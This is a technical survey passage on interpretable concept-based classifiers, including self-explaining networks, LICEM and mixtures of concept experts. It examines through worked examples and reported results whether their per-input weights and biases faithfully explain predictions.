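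‖w(x) − w(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖c(x) − c(x₀)‖

They compare the change in the weights with the change in the scores rather than in the pixels, because the model should behave like a linear function of its concepts. Both δ and L can differ between inputs, since a single limit for the whole dataset might be too strict.

If someone edits a photograph gradually without changing any concept score, the right-hand side of this condition is zero at every step, so the weights cannot change. If the bias does not depend on the sample, the label also stays the same. A crow and a raven with identical scores could then get different labels only if no such gradual edit leads from one photograph to the other. A fully stable model might therefore lose much of the accuracy it gained through the side channel from information outside the concepts.

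The condition allows any finite L, so it does not ensure that a weight equals the local effect. The example with w = c = x satisfies it with L = 1, although the displayed weight is half the true derivative. With one concept, the hidden term can be as large as L · |c| times the rate at which the score changes, so the readout is reliable only when L · |c| is small compared with the weight.

Because the condition is hard to enforce directly, training uses a penalty on the hidden term:

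‖∇f(x) − Σⱼ wⱼ(x)∇cⱼ(x)‖

∇ denotes the rates of change with respect to each input number. The first term is how the output actually changes, and the second is how it would change if the weights were constant. By the product rule, the penalty equals ‖Σⱼ cⱼ(x)∇wⱼ(x)‖. For x² at x = 1, this is 2 − 1 = 1. Training minimises the label loss plus λ times this penalty, and the builder chooses λ according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose for stability.

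Weights can be unstable even when the penalty is small. Exclusive-or can also be solved by giving the higher of the crown and breast scores a weight of 1 and the lower a weight of −1. The total is then |c₁ − c₂|, and the penalty is zero except where the two scores are equal. Locally constant weights can therefore overcome the limits of a linear head. But for a bird with both marks, crown and breast scores of 0.98 and 0.97 give contributions of +0.98 and −0.97, while scores of 0.97 and 0.98 give −0.97 and +0.98. The label is the same and the total is 0.01 in both cases, but the explanation is reversed.

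### How stable the explanations are in practice

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reached 99.1% accuracy without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one, λ = 1. Without the penalty, slight changes to a digit could produce highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations. A penalty with λ = 0.0002 made the explanations more consistent. On two small tabular datasets, stability traded off against accuracy overall, but the penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting.

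One of these datasets was COMPAS, which contains criminal defendants' personal data and a company's scores for their risk of reoffending. The self-explaining network was 82.0% accurate, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. The penalty made the explanations more similar for two defendants whose data differed only in race.

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the point that maximised the ratio of the change in the weights to the change in the scores. Their networks were much more stable by this measure than LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a finished model from its responses to altered inputs. On the tabular data, however, the inputs served as the concepts. Any network whose weights have bounded slopes then satisfies the stability condition, so these results show only how large L is. They do not show whether the weights stay stable when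 a separate encoder computes the scores from an image.

They also tested whether the weights reflected each concept's importance. They removed one concept at a time and compared the fall in the predicted class's probability with that concept's weight. In a model that adds up contributions, removing a concept changes the total by exactly its contribution. The arbitrary weights in the crow example would also do well on this test, so doing well on it is little evidence that the concepts matter.

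*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) tested a different kind of instability. It used the original code to train a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then searched for small pixel changes that would disturb the concept scores. An altered 9 still looked like a 9, but its scores were close to those of a 2. The scores of altered digits were often closer to those of digits from another class than the scores of unaltered digits from the same class were to each other.

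In this attack, the scores changed a lot while the weights hardly changed, so the ratio that measures stability was small. A model can satisfy the stability condition and still produce a misleading explanation, because the condition does not limit how fast the scores change with the pixels. A builder should test the scores and the weights separately.

### When the weights already contain the label

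The idea of varying weights is older than self-explaining networks. Hastie and Tibshirani's varying-coefficient models (1993) let the coefficients of a regression depend smoothly on other variables. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) replaced the smooth functions with a neural network. In one task, the model predicts whether a household is poor from survey answers and a satellite image. The network computes the weights from the image, and the model applies them to the answers, so the same answer can count differently in a city and in a village.

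This separation makes the weights easier to justify, because the image describes the setting and the survey describes the household. But Al-Shedivat and colleagues point out that the network may learn to ignore the survey answers. If the image predicts poverty well enough, the network can output one set of weights for every poor household and another for every other household, so that each set gives the same label almost regardless of the answers. They warn that this can happen when the readable inputs are computed from the context, as they always are in a concept bottleneck model that computes both scores and weights from one image.

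To prevent it, they reward the model for weights that do not give away the label. During training, they apply the weights from each example to the scores of every example in the same batch and average the predictions:

p̄ᵢ(y) = (1/n) Σⱼ P(y | cⱼ, wᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples in the batch, wᵢ holds the weights from example i, and cⱼ holds the scores of example j. If the average is close to the prediction for example i, the weights alone determine the label. The reward is the cross-entropy between the prediction for example i and this average. Al-Shedivat and colleagues use this cross-entropy to estimate the entropy H(y | w), the uncertainty about the label that remains when only the weights are known.

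This exposes the weights that the formula produced in the crow example. They are all positive, so they favour crow for any photograph whose scores lie between 0 and 1. A builder can make the same check after training by swapping concept scores between test images. If the predictions hardly change, the scores have little effect on them.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues show the effect on a small synthetic dataset with two classes, in which the context alone identifies the class. The model chose between two sets of weights. Without the entropy reward, it used each set for only one class. With the reward, it chose weights that separated the two classes within each context.

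They also prove a lower bound on how much accuracy the readable inputs add to what the weights alone could achieve. If the model's accuracy is at least 1 − ε and H(y | w) is at least δ bits, the gain is at least

(δ − 1) / log₂ m − ε

where m is the number of classes. For 200 bird species, a model with 80% accuracy and a remaining uncertainty of 5 bits must owe at least 32 percentage points of its accuracy to the scores. For two classes the bound is useless, because δ cannot exceed 1 bit and the result is never positive.

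A concept can be irrelevant even at maximum entropy if the same image determines both its score and its weight. For example, if half the crows and half the ravens had a glossy back, this concept could not help to tell them apart.

| Photograph | Glossy-back score | Weight | Bias | Crow's margin over raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Crow | 0.2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Raven | 0.8 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
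| Raven | 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

If the four cases are equally common, each set of weights and each score appears equally often with crows and ravens, so neither predicts the species on its own. Together they give the right label every time, because the weight network identifies the species and sets the sign that makes the score produce that label. Swapping scores between photographs would change half the predictions, which would make the concept seem important.

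The stability condition rules out this solution if gradual changes can turn one species into the other without changing the glossy-back score, because the weight would have to change sign along the way. The two safeguards therefore address different failures. A builder can also train a linear head with global weights on the same scores. In this example, that head would do no better than guessing, which would show that the accuracy came from the weight network.

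### Adding sample-dependent weights to named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) applied the design to concept bottleneck models. The model scores both annotated concepts and concepts that it learns without annotations. A shared image network produces a list of features h. One layer turns h into all the scores, and three other layers turn h into one weight per score. The prediction is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight, and training combines the label loss, the concept loss and the gradient penalty.

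The original method was too expensive for large photographs, because the penalty requires the rate of change of every concept with respect to every pixel. Sawada and Nakamura compute it with respect to the shared features instead:

‖∇ₕf − Σⱼ wⱼ∇ₕcⱼ‖

For the bird photographs, this reduces the table of derivatives to 1.4% of its original size. By the chain rule, the original penalty is zero whenever the new one is. But the original can still be large when the new one is small, because the image network may turn a slight change in the pixels into a big change in the features. The new penalty therefore protects less against changes to the photograph itself.

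They also replaced the decoder with a small network that learns to predict whether a set of unannotated scores and a list of features came from the same image. This helps the scores retain information about the image without a reconstruction step. Together, the changes cut the number of parameters to about 40% of what a direct combination of the two methods would need.

They compared three models on the CUB birds. The table gives the share of species predicted wrongly and the root-mean-square error of the concept scores.

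| Model | Annotated concepts | Learned concepts | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 112 | 0 | 19.9% | 0.031 |
| Self-explaining network | 0 | 256 | 19.1% | 0.053 |
| Combined model | 112 | 16 | 18.3% | 0.028 |
| Combined model | 112 | 144 | 17.7% | 0.028 |

The combined model came close to the 17.5% error of the black-box reference that Koh and colleagues trained. But it has both extra concepts and variable weights, which the ordinary bottleneck lacks, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The self-explaining network, which uses no concept annotations, also beat the ordinary bottleneck, so much of the gain may not depend on the named concepts.

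Another experiment supports this reading. Sawada and Nakamura replaced more and more of the 112 annotated concepts with learned ones. The ordinary bottleneck, which lost those concepts without replacement, became much less accurate, while the combined model's accuracy changed only slightly. The learned concepts had little correlation with the annotated ones they replaced, so the combined model seemed to be predicting the species by other means rather than rediscovering the same bird features.

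In the second dataset, BDD-OIA, a model must decide from a driving scene whether the car can go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The dataset has 21 annotated concepts, such as "traffic light is green", and the combined model added nine learned ones. Sawada and Nakamura measured performance by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is at most 1. Compared with the ordinary bottleneck, the combined model raised average F1 from 0.61 to 0.66 for the four actions and from 0.29 to 0.34 for the concepts. The concept score is still low. When the scores for named concepts are this unreliable, a correct sum of contributions gives the user little reason to believe that the model detected a green light.

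The learned concepts were also hard to interpret. Heat maps showed that one of them responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead. The explanation for a driving decision can therefore include a large contribution from a concept that no short name describes, as well as weights that are valid only for that image.

Debot and Marra classify this design as a side-channel model. As with other side channels, part of the accuracy gain may come from compensating for the limits of the linear head rather than from supplying information the concepts lack.

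### Gating fixed weights

A gate is a much more limited way to adapt the readout to the sample. The model has global weights, but for each input it switches most of the concepts off:

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gⱼ cⱼ

Here gⱼ is 1 if the gate keeps concept j and 0 otherwise, so the effective weight is either wᵢⱼ or zero. A user can audit all the weights in advance, and the network cannot reverse the sign of a weight for an individual photograph.

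*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses such gates to shorten explanations. Other concept models already have a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so each class uses only a few concepts. But different classes use different concepts, and nearly every concept has a nonzero score for every image. Schrodi and colleagues found that for each image, typically about 90% of the concepts affected the total of at least one class.

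Their model takes its concepts from a trained image network by finding directions that can be combined to rebuild the network's features. A concept's score is the similarity between its direction and the features of the image, minus a learned offset. The gate then keeps the k highest scores. The table shows the share of available concepts that affect a prediction, and the accuracy with and without the gate. Places-365 is a dataset of scenes.

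| | ImageNet | CUB birds | Places-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active concepts without gate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Active concepts with gate | 1.4% | 32.1% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy without gate | 79.8% | 75.2% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy with gate | 79.3% | 75.0% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy of the original network | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% |

On ImageNet, the gate reduced the number of active concepts from 3,000 to 42 and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The largest drop was 1.2 points, on Places-365. An earlier yes/no gate by Panousis and colleagues left 66.5% of the concepts active on ImageNet and was less accurate, at 77.4%.

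These counts include every concept that affects any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A user needs far fewer to understand why the model chose one class over another. In another model that Schrodi and colleagues tested, with an average of five nonzero weights per class, about 3,019 concepts affected a typical prediction, but the margin between two classes would involve only about ten. The gate is therefore most useful for someone who wants to understand all the class totals at once.

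The gate depends only on the concept scores, so it is not a side channel. Two photographs with the same scores keep the same concepts and get the same label, which prevents the model from using the trick from the proof above. The scores themselves can still leak information. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered concepts with random ones, accuracy fell quickly as the gate kept fewer of them, whereas the discovered concepts still worked well. Accuracy is therefore better evidence that the concepts are relevant when the gate is strict.

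Global weights also let a user repair the model. Schrodi and colleagues' classifier had labelled a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, as an eel. They showed the photograph to GPT-4o, which suggested raising the weight of one concept for the tench class. After the researchers scaled the change down using the training data, the classifier labelled the photograph correctly and its overall test accuracy did not fall. When a network computes the weights separately for each image, there is no single weight to edit.

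However, the gate can make the explanation change abruptly. In the crow example, a gate that keeps the two highest scores would drop the white belly, at 0.2, and keep the black wings and the curved beak. If the offsets are zero, crow's margin is 2.70 − 0.30 − 0.50 = 1.90. As the belly score rises, the margin stays at 1.90 until the belly passes the beak's 0.6 and replaces it, when the margin drops to 0.10. A user who corrects the belly score to above 0.6 would also see the beak disappear from the list.

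Schrodi and colleagues also tested a gate that avoids this jump. It subtracts a learned threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero, so a concept's contribution shrinks smoothly to zero as its score approaches the threshold. On ImageNet, it reached 79.1% accuracy with 1.6% of the concepts active. Each concept's contribution depends only on its own score, and any function of a single yes/no score is linear, so the gate cannot solve exclusive-or with yes/no concepts.

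## Computing linear weights from concept embeddings

The self-explaining networks in the previous section compute their weights from the whole input, so any detail of a photograph can change any weight. A more restricted design computes each concept's weight only from that concept's embedding and multiplies the concept's score by that weight. People can't interpret the embedding, but the explanation contains only the score and the weight.

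### Logical rules from embeddings

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) took the first step in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* with the Deep Concept Reasoner, which produces a logical rule instead of a sum. For each class, one small network takes a concept's embedding and outputs the concept's role, which is 1 if the rule requires the concept to be present and 0 if the rule requires it to be absent. Another network takes the same embedding and outputs the concept's relevance, and a relevance of 0 removes the concept from the rule. In their example, the rule for a banana is "yellow and not round", and softness has a relevance of 0 because bananas can be soft or hard.

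The model then applies the rule to the concept scores using fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. A relevant concept with a role of 1 contributes its score c, and one with a role of 0 contributes 1 − c. The rule's degree of truth is the smallest of these terms. If the rule for a banana is "yellow and not round", a fruit that scores 0.9 for yellow and 0.2 for round is a banana to a degree of min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8.

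Only the smallest term determines the result, so raising the score for yellow to 1 would change nothing, and a user cannot split the result into contributions. If a rule is true to a degree above 0.5, every fully relevant concept with a role of 1 must score above 0.5, and every one with a role of 0 must score below it. The signs in the rule therefore only repeat whether each relevant concept is present. The rule cannot list a concept that counted against the prediction, as the curved beak counted against the crow in the first section.

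The two networks can also determine the label by themselves. When the scores are clear-cut, the networks can make a class's rule true by assigning roles that match the scores, or false by reversing one relevant role. Running a rule exactly on named scores is therefore no better proof that the scores matter than computing an exact sum from them.

The rules can still be correct. On MNIST-Addition, the model reached 97.4% accuracy without labels for the individual digits, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition. Barbiero and colleagues summarise what the model does for a whole class by rounding the rules from all the training examples and joining them with "or". For a sum of 17, this gives "a 9 and then an 8, or an 8 and then a 9". They acknowledge that such a summary may not match the model's reasoning exactly.

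The model also found the correct rules for exclusive-or, but it could not have done so if each embedding held only its own concept and each relevance depended only on its own embedding. In the bird example, the rule for the first species must accept a bird with only a red crown and a bird with only a streaked breast. Each term would then have to be true whether its mark is present or absent, so the rule would also accept a bird with both marks, which belongs to the second species.

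The embeddings could easily have acquired extra information, because Barbiero and colleagues took them from a concept embedding model, which is trained to predict the label as well as the concepts. Their largest gains over readable models that received only the scores, up to about 25% in AUC, were on the Dot and CelebA tasks, where the scores lack information by design.

### A linear equation for each text

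*Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rule with a sum. Its model, LICEM, builds on the text classifiers mentioned in the first section. The motivating example is a drug review that reports side effects but says most other medications cause them too. A linear head with global weights gives side effects the same weight in every text and predicts a negative review, while LICEM can give them a small weight in this text and a larger one in another.

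A large language model, Mixtral 8x7B, first turns the text into a vector of 4,096 numbers. De Santis and colleagues leave this model unchanged during training. A concept embedding layer then produces an embedding eⱼ and a score cⱼ between 0 and 1 for each concept. Two further networks, ρ and β, compute the linear equation:

wᵢⱼ = ρᵢ(eⱼ)

bᵢ = βᵢ(e₁, e₂, …, eₖ)

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

The network ρ reads one embedding at a time and outputs that concept's weight for every class, which can be any positive or negative number. The network β reads all the embeddings together and outputs a bias for every class. De Santis and colleagues call the bias optional, but without it the model could not choose between the classes when a text's scores are all 0, because every class total would also be 0.

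Training minimises

concept loss + λ_y · task loss + λ_w‖w‖₁ + λ_b‖b‖₂

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalising it shortens the explanation. The last term penalises the size of the biases to keep the model from relying too much on them. De Santis and colleagues set λ_y to 0.5 and both λ_w and λ_b to one millionth. No term penalises weights that change abruptly, so nothing enforces the stability condition from the previous section.

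### A restaurant review worked through

Take an invented review: "The pasta was excellent and the waiter could not have been kinder, but the room was so loud that we left early." Suppose a model trained on CEBaB misses the compliment to the waiter and scores good service at only 0.2. The table leaves out the neutral class.

| | Score | Positive weight | Negative weight | Positive contribution | Negative contribution | Share of margin |
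|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.08 | −0.72 | 1.80 |
| Good service | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Good ambiance | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Good noise level | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Bias | | | | −1.50 | 1.80 | −3.30 |
| Total | | | | −0.13 | 0.87 | −1.00 |

The model predicts a negative review with a probability of about 73%, although all four concepts count towards a positive one and only the bias counts against it. The contribution from "good noise level" can hardly reflect the loud room, because a noisy restaurant scores near 0 on that concept, and multiplying that score by any moderate weight gives almost nothing. At a score of 0.1, the concept would need a weight of −20 to lower the margin by 2.

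A model with global weights also gives absent concepts contributions near zero, but its bias is the same for every review, so the user can treat it as a fixed starting point and see which compliments are missing. LICEM's bias changes with the text, and the explanation does not show why.

### Where the ability to solve exclusive-or comes from

Suppose that each embedding contains information only about its own concept, and that the bias is constant. The term w₁c₁ then depends only on the red crown, and w₂c₂ only on the streaked breast. If z is the margin of the first species over the second, it has the form b + h₁(c₁) + h₂(c₂), where h₁ and h₂ can be any functions. It follows that

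z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(1,0) + z(0,1)

because both sides contain the same terms. But exclusive-or requires both margins on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive. However large the weight network is, this model fails.

With yes/no scores, such a model is a linear head with global weights, since each concept contributes nothing when absent and a fixed amount when present. Embeddings that also hold details about their own concept are more useful. For example, the side-effects embedding could include how severe the effects are, and the weight could then depend on severity. A reader can easily accept such a weight, but it still cannot make the effect of one concept depend on another.

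LICEM can therefore solve exclusive-or only if information leaks into the embeddings or the bias varies between inputs. The crown's embedding can carry information about the breast, as it does in a concept embedding model. Alternatively, the bias network β can compute the product c₁c₂ if it has a hidden layer. In the next table, both weights are fixed at 1 and the bias is −0.5 − 2c₁c₂.

| Red crown | Streaked breast | Crown's contribution | Breast's contribution | Bias | Margin |
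|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

All four labels are correct. For the bird with both marks, though, the explanation lists each mark as evidence for the first species, while the model predicts the second. It predicts the second because the bird has both marks, but this appears only as a larger negative bias. Like a self-explaining network, the model could also make the whole prediction through the bias. De Santis and colleagues evaluated LICEM only on text, so no experiment shows which of these solutions training would produce.

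### What to check in the bias

The penalty on the bias is too weak to rule this out. With their settings, a single bias of 5 adds at most 0.000025 to the loss for one text, even if the penalty squares it. Raising the probability of the correct label from 90% to 91% lowers the loss by about 0.0055, more than 200 times as much.

A user should first check whether the explanation includes the bias. De Santis and colleagues' plots show only the products wᵢⱼcⱼ for the predicted class, so a user should ask for the difference between the biases of the two classes being compared. In the restaurant example, this difference is −3.30, while the contributions of the four concepts add up to 2.30, so the concepts alone would have given the opposite label.

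A builder can check the whole model by replacing the bias with its average over the training texts and measuring accuracy again. A large fall means that the changing bias carried information about the label. The builder can also drop the concept terms and predict from the bias alone. If accuracy stays high, the listed contributions add little to it. Training with a constant bias from the start avoids this problem, but information can still leak through the weights. To test for this, the builder can rewrite the remark about the pasta and see whether the weight for service changes. The weight should stay the same if the service embedding describes only the service.

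A small user study suggests that the concepts often account for the label on CEBaB. De Santis and colleagues asked 46 people to infer the model's prediction from its explanation, and both experts and non-experts did so with good accuracy. That would be difficult if the bias usually outweighed the concepts. Participants also found LICEM's explanations more plausible than the Deep Concept Reasoner's rules, but an explanation can be plausible without reflecting why the model made the prediction.

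### Accuracy with human concept labels

Three of the text datasets De Santis and colleagues used have concept labels from people: CEBaB, MultiEmotions-IT and the drug reviews. MultiEmotions-IT contains Italian social media comments. Its concepts are joy, trust, sadness and surprise, and the label is whether the comment is favourable. In the drug reviews, the concepts are effectiveness and side effects, and the label is the patient's overall satisfaction. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The network without concepts is a small classifier on the same Mixtral vectors.

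| Model | CEBaB | MultiEmotions-IT | Drug reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 88.8 | 80.0 | 63.7 |
| Concept scores, linear head | 71.4 | 42.7 | 34.6 |
| Concept scores, decision tree | 77.2 | 65.0 | 47.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 89.6 | 83.3 | 66.8 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 88.1 | 82.0 | 65.4 |
| LICEM | 89.9 | 83.5 | 66.8 |

LICEM is as accurate as the concept embedding model, even though it has to express its predictions as a weighted sum of scores. With Mixtral as the text encoder, it also slightly outperforms the network without concepts. When De Santis and colleagues instead fine-tuned BERT, a smaller language model, LICEM's accuracy on CEBaB was 87.9%, compared with 90.7% for the network without concepts.

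The large advantage over the linear head is harder to interpret, because that baseline seems to have trained badly. Its accuracy varied by 7 to 10 points between runs. On the drug reviews, its accuracy was 34.6%, while random guessing would be right half the time if the label is binary, as De Santis and colleagues describe it. The linear model also predicted the concepts less accurately. Its macro F1, which weights rare and common concept values equally, was 64 on CEBaB, compared with 75 for LICEM, and the gap was at least 16 points on the other two datasets. Some of the difference in the table therefore comes from concept errors, which a better encoder could reduce without changing the readout.

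### Concept labels from a language model

Giving every model the same concept scores removes this difference. De Santis and colleagues asked Mixtral whether each concept applied to a text and used its yes/no answers directly as scores, so training needs no concept loss or human annotation. They also trained a separate concept encoder on these answers, but it can only approximate them and usually predicted the concepts less well.

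Measured against human annotations, Mixtral's answers had a macro F1 of 84 on CEBaB and 83 on the drug reviews, while LICEM trained on the human labels reached 75 and 81. On the Italian comments, Mixtral's answers scored only 64, while the trained LICEM scored 76. De Santis and colleagues suggest that Mixtral saw less Italian than English in training, and warn that its answers can also depend on the question's wording. As a baseline, they gave all texts of the same class identical concept labels, much as the majority vote does for CUB species. Mixtral's answers were far more accurate than these labels on the two English datasets and somewhat more accurate on the Italian one.

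For datasets without concept annotations, the language model also proposed the concepts. In one such dataset, the task is to recognise signs of depression in Reddit posts, and the six concepts include hopelessness, fatigue and sleep disturbances. The table gives accuracy in per cent when all the concept models use Mixtral's answers.

| Dataset | Concepts | Linear head | Decision tree | LICEM | Concept embeddings | No concepts |
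|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 4 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| MultiEmotions-IT | 4 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 84.5 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Drug reviews | 2 | 47.4 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 63.7 |
| Depression posts | 6 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| IMDb film reviews | 4 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| TREC-50 questions | 6 | 45.7 | 46.8 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Banking-77 queries | 4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
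| CLINC-OOS requests | 4 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 85.1 |

On CEBaB, LICEM's lead over the linear head shrinks from 18 points to 7, so much of the earlier gap did come from the weak baseline. Four yes/no answers have only 16 combinations, so the decision tree's accuracy roughly approximates the best any head could achieve with these scores. The tree barely beats the linear head on CEBaB, so LICEM's further gain of nearly 6 points probably comes from information that reaches the label through the weights and the bias. The same is probably true of LICEM's 15-point lead over the tree on the depression posts, where LICEM matches the network without concepts.

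This is clearest on the last two datasets, Banking-77 and CLINC-OOS. Banking-77 has 77 classes of bank customer requests, and CLINC-OOS has 151 classes. A head that uses only the scores can output at most 16 different labels on either dataset, but LICEM correctly classified 89% of the banking queries and 77% of the CLINC-OOS requests. One of the CLINC-OOS concepts is "intent-specific keywords". A user would need to know which keywords were found, and LICEM can't report that, although it can report how much the concept contributed to a class.

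LICEM matches the network without concepts on sentiment and depression but trails it by 2 to 9 points on the three datasets with many classes. On film reviews, prompting Mixtral directly for the label gave 95.1% accuracy, well above every concept model.

With Mixtral's answers as scores, the Deep Concept Reasoner stays within three points of LICEM on every dataset, but with a trained concept encoder it reached only 17.7% on CLINC-OOS, compared with 73.0% for LICEM. De Santis and colleagues attribute LICEM's advantage to a weighted sum being simpler to learn. *CLMN* (2025), which uses similar role and relevance networks for text, also predicts that rules alone will classify badly because they do not make full use of the text's features. The CEBaB results show that how well rules classify depends on the task.

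A builder can also look for better features before adding embeddings. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Based Feature Generation from Text for Interpretable Machine Learning* that readable features generated by a language model performed about as well as embeddings from SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* presents a model that learns concepts without annotations. The model still relies on embeddings and a separate linear combination for each input, so its weights and bias need the same checks.

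### What a correction changes

Suppose a reader of the restaurant review notices the kind waiter and corrects the score for good service from 0.2 to 1. If the correction changes only the score, the weight for service in the margin stays at 1.00, so the contribution of service rises from 0.20 to 1.00.

In a concept embedding model, however, the score also determines how the "present" and "absent" vectors are mixed. Correcting the score therefore changes the embedding, and with it the weight that a network computes from the embedding. Suppose the "present" vector gives service a weight of 3.00 in the margin and the "absent" vector gives it 0.50. If the weight network is linear, the original score of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.2 × 3.00 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 1.00, and correcting the score to 1 gives 3.00. The bias network takes the same embedding as input, so the bias may also change, here to −3.80.

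| Share of margin | Before | Score corrected | Score and embedding corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Good service | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Good ambiance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Good noise level | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias | −3.30 | −3.30 | −3.80 |
| Margin | −1.00 | −0.20 | 1.30 |
| Label | Negative | Negative | Positive |

The reader can work out the middle column from the original explanation, but not the last column. If she set a score to 0 instead, that concept would contribute nothing in either case, and the results could differ only if the bias changed.

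De Santis and colleagues describe an intervention as replacing a predicted concept with its true label, but don't specify whether the embedding changes too. They trained the embedding models with such replacements half the time, as *Concept Embedding Models* advises. In that design the replacement happens before the vectors are mixed, so the weight probably changes as well. Anyone who needs predictable corrections would need to check this in the code.

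To measure how much corrections help, they replaced a growing share of predictions with true labels and computed the area under the curve of accuracy gains. With human-labelled training data, LICEM scored 2.9 on CEBaB, against 1.9 for concept embeddings and 0.5 for the linear head. LICEM also did best on the drug reviews, but concept embeddings gained almost twice as much on the Italian comments. When Mixtral supplied the scores, the linear head gained nearly as much as LICEM on CEBaB, 2.9 against 3.0. Corrections therefore improve LICEM's accuracy, but a user may still be unable to predict what a particular correction will do.

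### How much each concept affects the prediction

De Santis and colleagues also report the causal concept effect, which is the average change in the prediction when someone switches a concept from absent to present:

effect = E[ŷ | set cⱼ = 1] − E[ŷ | set cⱼ = 0]

Both averages use the same texts. The function *torch concepts.nn.compute cace* in PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept models, computes the effect this way from the predicted probabilities.

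The concepts with the largest effects were food and service on CEBaB, and joy and trust on the Italian comments. On average, LICEM's effects were at least as large as those of concept embeddings and consistently larger than those of the Deep Concept Reasoner and the ordinary concept models. De Santis and colleagues conclude that LICEM relies more on the scores than on the embeddings and should therefore be less affected by leakage.

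This conclusion holds only if the intervention leaves the embedding unchanged. In the restaurant review, ignoring any change in the bias, switching good service from 0 to 1 adds 1.00 to the margin if the weight is fixed, but 3.00 if the weight changes with the embedding. A large effect could therefore come partly from the change in the embedding. A large effect for food also doesn't rule out a bias that already favours the correct label for other reasons.

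A small average effect can also be misleading, because opposite changes cancel. In the exclusive-or example, giving a bird a red crown changes its species from the second to the first if its breast is plain, and from the first to the second if its breast is streaked. If the two breast types are equally common, the crown's average effect is zero, even though it changes every bird's label.

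## Choosing among a fixed set of linear formulas

LICEM generates a new linear equation for every text, so nobody can read all of its equations before using it. A model can instead learn a handful of formulas, keep them fixed after training, and choose one for each input. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis and colleagues build such a model, the M-CBE. It has a concept encoder and a selector network that maps the input to a probability for each of M formulas. With several classes, each formula is a linear head with its own weights and biases for every class.

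Suppose the selector chooses between two formulas for crow's margin over gull. Formula A is the linear head from the first section, and formula B is invented. The scores are hard. The last column gives the margin for a bird with black wings, a curved beak and no white belly.

| | Black wings | White belly | Curved beak | Bias | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A | 3.0 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
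| Formula B | 0.5 | −3.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

An ornithologist can check both formulas before the model classifies anything. Under either one, a white belly lowers crow's margin by 3.5, and every bird with a white belly gets the label gull. The formulas give the same label for six of the eight possible combinations of marks. The label depends on the selector only for the bird in the table and for a bird with none of the three marks.

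### The probability model and its training

The model combines its parts as

p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) · Σₘ p(m | x) · p(y | c, formula m)

Here p(c | x) comes from the concept encoder, p(m | x) is the selector's probability for formula m, and the last factor is that formula's prediction from the concepts. With M = 1, the model reduces to the ordinary linear concept model. De Santis and colleagues describe LICEM as the limiting case in which M grows without bound.

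Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one example is

−log p(c | x) − log Σₘ p(m | x) · p(y | c, formula m)

In practice, the label term has a weight of 0.1. Suppose two formulas give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. A selector that gives each formula a probability of 0.5 has a label loss of 0.60. Raising the better formula's probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.19. The selector therefore learns to pick whichever formula predicts the label best, and nothing in the loss requires that formula to use the concepts.

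De Santis and colleagues train the formulas on true concept values and round yes/no concepts, which limits leakage through the scores. They make the selector's choice increasingly all-or-nothing during training. At test time, the model draws one formula at random according to the selector's probabilities and uses only that one. If the selector spreads its probability over several formulas, the same photograph can therefore get different labels on different runs. Always using the most probable formula would prevent this.

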